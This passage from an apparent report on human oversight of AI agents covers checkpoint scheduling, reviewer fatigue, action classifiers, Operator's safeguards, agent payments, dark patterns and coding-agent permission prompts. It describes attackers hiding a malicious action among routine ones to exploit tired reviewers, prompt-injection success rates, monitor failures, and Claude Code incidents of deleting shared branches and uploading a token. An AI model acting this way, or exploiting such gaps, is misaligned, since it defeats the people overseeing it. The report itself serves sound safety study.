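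Solving for V(3) as before gives a total of 2.39 units. Stopping after step 4 costs 1 + 0.85 × 1.53 + 0.15 × (2 + 2.39), or 2.96. The extra check costs more than it saves, so the agent should go straight to step 5. Repeating the calculation for the earlier positions gives the full schedule:

| Steps already verified | Best next checkpoint | Expected cost from here |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.53 |
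| 3 | After step 5 | 2.39 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.22 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.48 |
| 0 | After step 2 | 7.51 |

If nothing goes wrong, the user checks twice, after step 2 and at the end. (Zhou and colleagues' solution matches this if their "state 1" means that step 1 is about to run.) The early check is worthwhile because the first two steps are the least reliable, and 51% of runs have gone wrong by the end of step 2. By the same equation, checking after every step would cost 8.96 units, and checking only at the end would cost 9.68.

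More reliable agents need fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step task, a method for placing checkpoints put one at nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it kept only the final check. About 15% of those runs would still contain an error, but occasionally finding the error and redoing the work takes less time than stopping every run for more checks.

### The test with 48 people

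Zhou and colleagues then tried the method on 48 people from a university community. They simulated the agents so they could set the speed of each step and where the error occurred. Participants did each task twice with different content, once with the scheduled checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

| Task | Steps | Assumed success per step | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a shopping cart | 8 | 87.5% | 47.6 s (17%) |
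| Editing an image | 12 | 91% | 17.4 s (7%) |
| Cooking in the game *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 49.0 s (16%) |

Overall, the checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred checking at the end.

The experiment doesn't show how the schedule compares with checking every step, because nobody in it did that. The researchers did simulate schedules with randomly placed checkpoints, ranging from about one per task to one per step. Both extremes were slow, and the calculated schedule was slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checks. Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing a sensible number of checkpoints. Their exact positions may matter more when some steps are much riskier than others, but here every step in a task was equally reliable.

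The time saved also depended on when the error happened. Checkpoints made the task about 29% faster when the error came early, 2% faster when it came in the middle, and 4.5% slower when it came late.

The comparison included only runs with an error, because each participant's one error-free trial had no counterpart to compare it with. Based on the researchers' success rates, about a third of runs would be error-free, and the extra checks only add time to those runs. The average time saving in real use could therefore be smaller than 13.54%, although real runs can also contain several errors, which would favour early checks.

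The model also weights the time users spend working and waiting equally. On average, the agent's execution took 78% of the time, while users spent 32 seconds confirming and 22 seconds diagnosing. Someone who does other work while the agent runs might prefer a single check at the end, even if the task takes 36 seconds longer.

### When one step buys a ticket

Suppose that step 4 of the example fills in a booking form and step 5 pays for a non-refundable ticket. The schedule has no check between steps 2 and 5, so the user wouldn't see a wrong date until it appeared on the receipt. The equation counts redoing the payment as one unit, even though the agent can't get the money back.

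Adding a loss of L units whenever the agent pays based on a wrong form fixes this. With three verified steps, going straight to the end then comes to 2.39 + 0.18L units. Always stopping after step 4 comes to 3.06 units, with no L term because the user can correct the form before any money moves. This is a little more than 2.96 because the agent now stops again after each correction. Stopping is better once L exceeds about 3.8 units. If a unit is ten seconds, that is 38 seconds of the user's time, and almost anyone would give up far more than that to avoid wasting $400 on a ticket.

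The agent also has to stop for the check before it pays, with the payment ready but not sent. If one step both fills in the form and pays, a checkpoint after that step is too late. *Revisable by Design* (2026) states the general principle that once an agent has taken an action it can't exactly reverse, no algorithm can avoid having to make up for it. A better language model doesn't change this, but reordering the work can help. If the agent buys the ticket last, the user may notice a wrong date while choosing the hotel.

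Zhou and colleagues' scheduling model considers only error rates and time, not the importance of the task. Their participants wanted more checks for important tasks, such as planning a trip, and fewer for groceries, but the model scheduled more for groceries because agents often failed with shopping carts. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is, but they didn't test them.

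*Designing for Doubt* (2026) shows how software can force an agent to stop. In its example, a user tells an agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus. The software blocks the payment because two employees match the name and the user has given no reason for the bonus. Once the agent knows which Sarah the user means, a second check searches the conversation for explicit approval, finds none and blocks the payment again. The agent's instructions also tell it not to ask again if the user has already approved.

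### Errors that the user doesn't recognise

In the checkpoint model, a user who looks at a wrong result always sees that it is wrong. In the first study, however, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of the 40 trials. Two of these trials involved hotels that were arguably acceptable, such as one that cost slightly more but had better transport. In the other three, participants playing *Overcooked* saw that something had gone wrong but overlooked the original mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

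A missed error is especially harmful in this model because a user who approves a result assumes that all the earlier steps were correct. In the five-step example, the work is wrong by step 2 in 51% of runs. A user who misses one wrong result in five would approve faulty work at that point in about 10% of runs. If the final result then looked wrong, the user would start searching at step 3, after the step that caused the error.

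Reviewers are particularly likely to miss some errors. In the programming tasks of *Looks Fine to Me*, a "blatant" defect made the visible tests fail, while code with a "silent" defect passed them but broke a less obvious requirement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and were confident while missing silent defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of the particular fault.

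According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, long histories of an agent's actions overwhelm people, but summaries can hide errors in execution. The study's improved interface raised users' confidence most when they were wrong.

Users can also report an error that isn't there, which the checkpoint model does not account for. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) found that agents damage correct work when someone wrongly tells them it is faulty. One remedy was a gate that blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited checkable evidence or the user confirmed a second time. It reduced this over-correction by about 72% across two recent models. If a traveller misreads a correct date and reports it as wrong, such a gate could stop the agent from cancelling a good booking.

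### Attention as a limited budget

In the model, each check takes time but doesn't make the user less alert for the next one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) examines what happens if attention runs out. Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge, as "safe" (42), "needs approval" (52) or "block" (31). Fixed rules or a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and any action that reached a chosen threshold went to a reviewer.

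Turan set the penalty at 1 for a needless question, 5 for allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 for allowing one that should have been blocked. With a reviewer who never tires, the best policy was to ask about almost everything. The risk scores separated dangerous actions from safe ones so poorly that catching every dangerous action meant asking about nearly all the safe ones too.

Turan then added fatigue, an idea that the paper credits to earlier work:

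**reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, reviews so far − capacity))**

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action at first. The chance of catching one falls to one half by the 50th review and is one fifth from the 65th onwards. The table shows how this changes the best policy.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
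|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking less made the system safer. But even the best policy for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 sends them 80 actions, because the risk scores are so weak that an exhausted reviewer is still better than none. A reviewer's limited attention is therefore a weak reason to ask less unless the application can identify which questions to drop.

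These results come from a simulation with no human reviewers. As Turan points out, the benefit of asking less follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The formula also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes at first, and it has no term for breaks. The labels are open to dispute too. When a language model judged the same actions in the roles of three different reviewers, it called 87 of them safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer and only 45 as the "cautious" one.

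Attackers can also exploit a reviewer's fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action among routine ones. When the system requested approval for 88% of the routine actions, 50 routine actions were enough for the reviewer to approve the malicious one 40% of the time. When it requested approval for 26%, the reviewer kept catching the malicious action until there were about 100 routine actions. The simulation measures only whether a tired reviewer approves the attack. Asking less often also increases the risk that a malicious action with a low score runs without review.

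Agents with similar accuracy can need quite different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Several agents may also compete for the same person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled agents that lack a piece of information and can search for it, ask the user, or do other work. An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because the user can answer while it works. If it finds the answer first, it can withdraw the question.

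Which question the user should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. In one example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has only a 10% chance. With just these two, the user should answer A first. If a third task, C, also needs an answer from the user, the user should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the user free for C.

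On 864 artificial sets of three or four tasks, Wang and colleagues' method reduced a combined measure of delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18 to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. In these tests, the user always answers correctly and never gets tired, so the method manages the queue for the user's attention without accounting for the quality of that attention.

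### Execute, ask or refuse

An application can save attention by asking only about the actions that need it. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small language model to make that choice. It reviews each action before the agent takes it and selects one of three responses:

- **Execute:** the action is clearly acceptable, such as searching for flights.
- **Ask:** the action isn't harmful in itself, but something about it needs the user's decision. A required detail may be missing, two files may have the same name, or the action may be a large payment.
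- **Refuse:** the action is unacceptable whatever the user wants, such as sending private data to an unauthorised recipient.

A large payment falls under "ask" even if the user has already formally authorised it. Unlike the time-based schedule, this rule would stop the agent before it bought the non-refundable ticket, no matter how reliable the agent had been.

The model assigns probabilities to "execute", "ask" and "refuse". If "refuse" is the most likely, the system refuses. Otherwise it divides the probability of "execute" by the combined probability of "execute" and "ask". It lets the action run if the result reaches a threshold, and asks if it doesn't. If the probabilities are 0.6 for "execute", 0.3 for "ask" and 0.1 for "refuse", the result is 0.67, so the system would ask at a threshold of 0.68 and let the action run at 0.65. A company can adjust the threshold without retraining the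 model. In the study, the best balance between the two kinds of error came at 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

The training and test data contain 9,203 steps, about half of them from agents working in real office software filled with invented data. Two language models labelled each step using a list of 14 situations, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. The table compares Safety Sentry with two of the larger models on the 1,436 test steps.

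| | Safety Sentry | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice overall | 91.0% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| Asked when it should have let the action run | 5.1% | 13.5% | 8.3% |
| Let the action run when it should have asked | 5.0% | 14.8% | 27.5% |
| Refused when it should have | 92.7% | 82.1% | 52.0% |

The comparison gives Safety Sentry an advantage, because it was trained on thousands of examples labelled by the same rules, while the larger models had only instructions. On an email service absent from its training data, its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank to 4.6 percentage points (85.4% against 80.8%). That is a difference of nine of the 198 test steps, which could be chance.

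Safety Sentry can also take the user's preferences into account. Some steps were tested with and without a note about the user that changed the right response, for instance because a cautious user wanted to approve changes that others would let through. Safety Sentry was right about 87% of the time with the note, close to its 88.4% without it, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. Contradictory or outdated notes reduced Safety Sentry's accuracy from 87% to 81% on a separate set of 100 examples.

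Even with these low error rates, an agent could ask many needless questions. About a third of the test steps called for a question, probably far more than in everyday use. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, of which five need the user's approval. At the test's error rates, it would ask about five needless questions and five useful ones. At the error rates for the unfamiliar email service, it would ask about 16 needless questions and fewer than five useful ones.

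The study measured whether Safety Sentry asked at the right moments, but no users answered its questions. If it asks about 95% of the actions that need approval, and the user catches half of the bad ones it asks about, only about 48% of the bad actions are stopped.

Judging actions one by one can also miss harm that builds up over several. Safety Sentry takes the agent's earlier actions as input but judges only the next one. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that an approval request should show the combined effect of the agent's actions and compare it with the user's original instructions. Suppose a traveller with a total budget of £500 lets an agent spend up to £150 on each booking. Four bookings of £140 would each be within the limit. An approval request for the fourth would have to show the £560 total, not just the £140, for the traveller to see that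 it would exceed the budget.

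## Agents that book and buy on the open web

An agent that buys a plane ticket makes a purchase that may be hard to undo, on a website that someone else controls. OpenAI set out safeguards for such purchases in January 2025, when it released Operator, an agent that used websites by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

### Operator's four safeguards

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the company ranked tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. It then chose different safeguards for different risks:

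- **Confirmation:** Operator was supposed to ask for approval before it completed a purchase, sent an email or took another action with outside effects.
- **Watch mode:** On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page.
- **Takeover:** The user took direct control of the browser to enter passwords and card details. OpenAI said at the launch that Operator neither collected this information nor took screenshots of it.
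- **Refusal:** Operator declined some tasks altogether, including bank transactions and buying or selling shares.

To find out how often the agent made mistakes without these safeguards, OpenAI gave it 100 requests like those it expected from users. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. With only 100 requests, the true rate of these worse errors could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%.

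OpenAI then tested whether the finished version of Operator asked for confirmation when it should. Across 607 tasks in 20 categories, it asked in 92% of the cases that called for it. Nobody recorded how often people noticed a wrong purchase when Operator asked about it, and OpenAI didn't report how often Operator asked needlessly.

OpenAI states that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, but doesn't explain the calculation. To reach 90% if Operator asks for confirmation in 92% of cases, users would have to catch about 98% of the errors they are asked about. If they caught only a third, as the physicians who reviewed AI drafts did, confirmations would stop about 31% of Operator's errors.

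Operator's watch mode had a similar weakness, since it could detect whether the user was active on the page but not whether they were reading it. Operator also refused 94% of the high-risk tasks in a set of artificial requests. Refusals don't depend on the user's attention, but they can't protect the user during purchases that the agent is meant to make.

Attackers can also cause errors deliberately by placing instructions for the agent in a web page or email, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injections that had worked on earlier versions. The model was susceptible to 62% of them without safeguards and 23% after extra training and other changes. OpenAI therefore added a separate monitor that paused Operator when something on the screen looked suspicious. The monitor caught 99% of 77 attempted injections and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens.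 If those false alarms were spread evenly, a purchase that took 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one needless pause.

OpenAI kept the same arrangement when it moved Operator to a newer model, o3. It listed confirmations, watch mode and refusals as the protections against the agent's own mistakes.

### One flight purchase in late 2026

OpenAI released its current personal agents, called dots, in September 2026. Each has its own computer in the cloud, with a browser and connections to other apps, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's Dots explained*. When a dot has no task, it can do background research, but it can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser.

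Dots became able to pay for things on 13 November, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for US Pro subscribers. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reports that the company extended dots to the Plus plan on 2 December, and the wallet to US Plus subscribers.

Suppose a user asks a dot for a $400 ticket for 3 June, and the airline accepts agents. The purchase would go roughly like this:

| Step | Who acts | What the user sees |
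|---|---|---|
| Search | The dot, in its own browser | The dot's messages, or its screen if the user chooses to watch |
| Choice of flight | The dot, or the user if the dot offers options | Whichever flights the dot reports |
| Passenger details | The dot, after signing in with a saved password | The form, but only if the user watches |
| Payment | The dot prepares it and the user approves it | The merchant, the items, the total and the card |
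| Ticket | The airline | The airline's confirmation |

*Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes built-in approval rules and rules that users write themselves. A rule that made the dot ask before choosing a flight would let the user check the date well before the payment.

CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) reports that every payment requires approval through a security check, such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the dot nor the merchant receives the real one.

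The wallet and the saved passwords serve the same purpose as takeover in Operator. They keep the card details safer but remove a chance to catch errors. Operator users who typed in their card number had the airline's own page in front of them, probably with the date on it. Wallet users see a summary, which is shorter and so may be easier to check, but they can catch a wrong date there only if the item's description includes the date. "One economy ticket, $400" looks the same for 3 May and 3 June. Approval by fingerprint identifies the user but doesn't show that they read the summary.

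Approving the payment for a flight doesn't guarantee a ticket, because the airline still has to accept the order. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* reports that retailers' fraud systems can flag an agent's genuine purchase as suspicious and decline or cancel it. A user who approves the payment and doesn't check the order afterward may wrongly believe they have a seat.

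Booked AI, a travel company, put the approval inside the conversation. The Paypers' *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* describes one real purchase. The agent got an offer from the airline through Travelport, which distributes fares, and the customer confirmed the flight and fare. The agent then paid through Mastercard without seeing the card number. Receiving the offer as data removes the risk of clicking the wrong date in a web calendar, though an agent can still search for the wrong date.

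OpenAI first tried an easier version of shopping with Instant Checkout, which let people buy from a merchant inside the chat, but soon backed away from it. Dagens' *Stunning admission* suggests that one reason may have been the complexity of cancellations, refunds and complaints. Travel sellers also have to deal with wrong bookings, disputed prices and disrupted trips. With the wallet, the merchant handles returns and customer service, so a user whose dot bought the wrong ticket has to take it up with the airline.

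OpenAI's personal agent, dots, competes with agents from other companies. Meta's Muse can make payments, according to The Paypers' *United Airlines restricts AI agents over security risks*. Walmart works with Meta on Muse, while Amazon blocks it. Another competitor is Google's Gemini Spark, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

Few people seem to buy through agents so far. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween, and that agents placed 500 of the food orders and booked four of the rides. Evidence on how often real customers approve a wrong purchase will therefore probably stay limited for a while.

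### Airlines that refuse agents

A careful user can still lose a correct booking if the airline doesn't accept agents. United announced on 11 November 2026 that outside AI agents could no longer book its flights without its permission. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, the ban covers agents that work under a traveller's supervision. United's new terms let it cancel such bookings without notice, although it will honour those made before the ban.

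Colhoun reports in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* that the ban also applies to travel agencies, fare-comparison platforms and browser extensions that act for a customer, so an agent can't avoid it by going through another seller. An agent would need this information before it paid, and a user shown the plan "book the cheapest flight" wouldn't see the problem.

United's stated reasons include exposed passwords and unintended purchases. It also points to check-in, where passengers must confirm that their bags contain no explosives or other banned items. An agent that ticks this box has not seen the bags. The airline also has a commercial motive, since its chief executive, Scott Kirby, has said he doesn't want "another middleman" between United and its customers.

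Southwest compromised with a ChatGPT plugin that lets people search for and compare flights, then sends them to the airline's website to pay. Travellers therefore see Southwest's page before paying, much as Operator users did during takeover. Reports about Delta conflict. Travel Noire writes that the airline makes some allowance for AI-assisted transactions, while Inquisitr lists it among the companies that ban purchases by agents.

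### Signing for a purchase

Banks and shops worry that customers who use agents will overspend, that agents will buy the wrong item, and that customers will claim they never authorised a purchase (Fortune, 2026). Payment mandates partly address these worries. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user has allowed the agent to buy. The signature lets others check that the user approved those terms and that nobody has changed them since.

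In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, a system for authorizing purchases by agents. If the user is present when the agent is ready to buy, they sign a "cart mandate", which fixes the exact items and the price. A user who expects to be away signs an "intent mandate" in advance, which sets conditions such as a maximum price and a time limit. The agent may then buy without asking again if the purchase meets those conditions.

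Mastercard used a similar record, called Verifiable Intent, in the Booked AI purchase. The customer was present and approved one specific booking and amount. If the payment details had differed from what the customer approved, the payment would have failed, and any further purchase would have needed a new approval.

A user's signature on an exact booking prevents the agent from paying for something else, but the user can still approve a mistake. If the user wanted a different date but signs a summary that lists 3 May, the payment matches the approval and goes through.

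When the user signs in advance, the conditions have to rule out the errors that the user would otherwise catch in review. Suppose the user allows "one ticket for 3 June, for no more than $450 in total". The table shows which errors the two limits would stop.

| Error | Limit of $450 | Travel date of 3 June |
|---|---|---|
| The fare rises to $600 before the agent pays | Stops it | No effect |
| The agent selects 3 May | No effect | Stops it |
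| The agent buys two tickets for $800 | Stops it | No effect |
| The agent picks a flight with a nine-hour stopover | No effect | No effect |
| The user wrote 3 June but meant 3 July | No effect | Makes the agent repeat the mistake |

Zhou and colleagues found that an agent's list of actions can differ from what the agent did, so the date limit works only if the software compares it with the airline's record of the booking.

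The limits that companies have announced for OpenAI's agents don't include a travel date. In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI planned to offer spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). NDTV's *ChatGPT Can Now Shop And Pay For You* (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually wants wallet users to set an amount, a product category and a period in which the agent may buy. None of these limits would rule out a flight in the wrong month, because the period restricts when the agent may spend money, not when the user flies.

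Loose limits also let agents make bad choices. A Visa executive suggested to Fortune that agents might one day be free to spend up to $1,500 on any airline that gets the customer to their destination. The cap would limit the customer's loss, but the agent could still pay $1,400 for a journey available at $400.

In a dispute, a signed mandate can help either side. A customer whose agent bought two tickets could show that they had signed for only one. But if the customer had signed for a flight on 3 May by mistake, the mandate would give the airline evidence against them. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* lists who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing as an unresolved question.

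### When the website is manipulative

Some websites use dark patterns, which are designs meant to steer customers into spending more or giving up personal data. A pre-ticked box for travel insurance is a common example. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the CHI 2026 conference, tested whether a human overseer protects an agent from these designs.

The researchers built 16 websites that resembled popular shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. They first ran six agents on these sites without supervision. Some agents noticed a trick and went along with it anyway. Two saw that a box for sharing information was already ticked and left it ticked. One saw a duplicate item in the basket and went on to the checkout.

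Operator did best, so the researchers used it in the second part with 22 people. Each person completed eight tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight by watching recordings of its work, which they could pause. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

On average across the 16 sites, people avoided the dark pattern 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing Operator. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their figures avoidance rose in ten, did not change in four and fell in two.

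In the first part, Operator avoided 11 of the dark patterns by itself and stopped to ask the user in the other five tasks. Those five include the tasks where overseers did worst, which is more worrying than the average result.

| Dark pattern | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded choices | 46% | 82% |
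| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only appears compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Average of these five | 33% | 54% |

On the other 11 patterns, overseers succeeded 98% of the time, but Operator hadn't needed help with those. When it left the decision to a person, that person avoided the trick only about half the time, which is still better than people did alone. Each figure comes from about 11 people, so the individual rows are uncertain.

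The overseers also succeeded partly because they were generally cautious. They often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and so avoided the dark pattern even if they hadn't noticed it. But every site in the experiment contained a dark pattern, so the results don't show how often the same caution would stop a booking on an honest site.

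Overseeing made people less aware of the tricks. They reported noticing no dark pattern 66% of the time when overseeing, against 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. Thirteen said they had to guess why it had made its choices, and eight had trouble switching between the panels showing the agent's plan and its actions. Similarly, a traveller who sees a single ticket in a payment summary can check its date and price but won't learn that the agent overlooked a cheaper flight.

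Participants were happy to let an agent fill in forms but wanted to make financial decisions themselves. One suggested that the agent present its top three choices and let the user pick. In a flight purchase, this would shift some of the user's attention from the payment to the choice of flight, where they can still compare alternatives.

The payment summary would also expose some tricks better than others. The list of items and the total would both reveal $35 of insurance added by the website, but neither would show that a pre-ticked box lets the airline share the passenger's details with advertisers. Tang and colleagues recommend that confirmations show what the agent inspected, which options it considered, and which tricks it flagged or ignored. For the flight, the summary could include "insurance removed" and "marketing consent left on", although the agent would first have to recognise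 that both matter.

The study used simplified websites and agents from 2025, so its success rates may not apply to dots or Muse. Real sites can also combine several tricks on one page.

### What the law offers after a wrong order

Some laws already require a check before an online order is placed, or let the buyer cancel afterwards. Most were written for a person sitting at a screen.

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 requires sellers to label the button that places a paid order with words such as "order with obligation to pay". If the label isn't clear, the consumer isn't bound by the order. In a 2022 case about a hotel booking, the EU's Court of Justice held that only the words on the button count, not the rest of the page. The requirement applies to plane tickets too. The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 also requires sellers to give consumers an effective way to find and correct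 input errors before ordering.

Both rules put duties on the seller, and neither deals specifically with mistakes by the buyer's own agent. An airline that labels its button properly and provides a review page apparently complies, even if only software reads that page. The buyer might argue that the agent clicked the button, so they never acknowledged the obligation to pay. That argument would be weaker if the buyer had just approved the total with a fingerprint.

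The 2011 directive also lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. If an agent orders the wrong shoes, the buyer can usually send them back. But this right doesn't cover passenger transport, so the buyer can't use it to cancel a flight that the agent booked for the wrong day.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that defines "electronic agent" broadly enough to include an airline's automated booking system. Section 10 lets an individual avoid the effects of an error they made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, but only if that agent provided no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly, must not have benefited from what they received, and must return it or follow the seller's reasonable instructions about it.

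This rule would help a traveller who typed 11 passengers instead of one on a site with no review page. It fits errors by the buyer's own agent poorly, because the agent made the error rather than the individual, and most airlines show a review page before payment. Under Section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. The buyer is therefore probably bound in most cases, although the ordinary law of mistake may still apply. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't settle the matter, because the faulty chatbot in that case belonged to the seller.

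The US rule on flight cancellations is more useful because customers don't need a reason to cancel, so it covers mistakes made by their own agents. The Department of Transportation adopted it in 2011 for airlines that fly to, from or within the country. If a customer books at least seven days before departure, the airline must either hold the fare for 24 hours without payment or allow cancellation within 24 hours without a penalty.

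The rule applies to airlines but not to online travel agencies, so the user may lose this protection if an agent books the same fare through one. An airline can also comply by offering the free hold instead of free cancellation. In that case, the agent would have to place the ticket on hold and let the user check it before paying, because the rule doesn't entitle the user to a refund after payment.

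### Adding a cancellation window to the confirmation

In the example from the start of this report, a $400 booking had a 10% chance of being wrong, so the expected loss was $40. Suppose, to use invented rates, that users catch 80% of the errors at the confirmation. Suppose also that they can cancel free of charge for a day and would catch 70% of the errors in that time.

| Safeguards | Expected loss from errors |
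|---|---|
| None | $40.00 |
| Confirmation only | $8.00 |
| Free cancellation only | $12.00 |
| Both, if independent | $2.40 |

The last figure, $40 × 0.2 × 0.3, assumes that a user who misses an error at the confirmation is as likely as anyone else to catch it later, which is probably too optimistic. Someone who believes the conference is in May will approve 3 May and see nothing wrong with the receipt. If users later catch only 30% of the errors they missed at the confirmation, the loss is $5.60.

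The agent can also fail to ask for confirmation, as Operator did for 8% of purchases in OpenAI's test. At that rate, a user who catches 80% of the errors in the purchases they are asked to confirm stops about 74% of all errors. The expected loss rises from $8 to $10.56 with confirmation alone, and from $2.40 to about $3.17 with an independent cancellation window.

The second check is more likely to catch an error the first missed if it uses different information. The airline's confirmation email comes from the booking itself, so it can show that the agent misreported the date. A calendar entry might show the flight next to the meeting it was meant for, and a travelling companion who receives the itinerary may know the right date even if the user doesn't. These checks don't interrupt the purchase, but someone has to make them before the 24 hours are up. For a flight that leaves in three days,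 the US rule doesn't guarantee free cancellation, so the expected loss stays at $8 unless the airline's own terms are more generous.

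## Permission prompts in coding agents

A coding agent, which writes and runs software on a programmer's computer, can ask for approval hundreds of times a day, while an agent that buys a plane ticket may need only one approval. Coding agents therefore provide the most direct evidence of how frequent requests affect users' attention.

### A prompt before every command

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands to carry out a task that the programmer describes in ordinary language. These commands can install software, delete data or send it elsewhere. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, the agent asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Each request is called a permission prompt and covers a single action.

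The prompts guard against real mistakes, such as those in Anthropic's log of incidents in its own offices. In one, the agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. In others, it uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to restructure a live database.

But the prompts come quickly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Users found three ways out:

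- **"Don't ask again":** the user clicks this on a prompt, and the agent stops asking about that kind of command.
- **Allow-rules:** the user lists commands in a settings file that the agent may always run.
- **Bypass mode:** the user turns off every prompt.

Many Claude Code users limit or skip permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for commands, and 62% of users had either tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

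Many of the allow-rules were much broader than they looked. A typical one lets the agent run any Python program. Such a program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so the rule permits almost everything the prompts were meant to catch.

Some people grant broad permission just to dismiss a prompt. Of the 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they clicked "Always Allow" for this reason, and only three said they read prompts carefully. The ordinary button allowed unrestricted use of the whole tool, so the researchers built a version in which "Always Allow" applied only within set limits. People used this version of the button more than the ordinary one, but each click granted less permission.

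*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, it reported 97%. It didn't explain the difference, which could come from less careful users, a better agent or a different way of counting.

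It is tempting to conclude that people who approve 97% of requests aren't reading them. But most requests are harmless, and a careful reader should approve those. Suppose two users each receive 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are dangerous:

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless commands refused | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

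One has a catch rate of 100% and the other of zero, and the approval rate can't tell them apart.

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the figure as a sign that many users approve them by reflex. Users are willing to refuse in other cases, since Anthropic also reports that they reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

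That doesn't show that the 3% is a symptom of fatigue, though. People can reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, but few programmers care how the agent searches a folder. Frequent rejection also doesn't mean that people reject the right plans. In He and colleagues' experiment with an assistant that made bookings and payments, participants trusted faulty plans as often as correct ones.

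### One dangerous command per tester

Measuring the catch rate takes requests that are already known to be dangerous. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that included such requests. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

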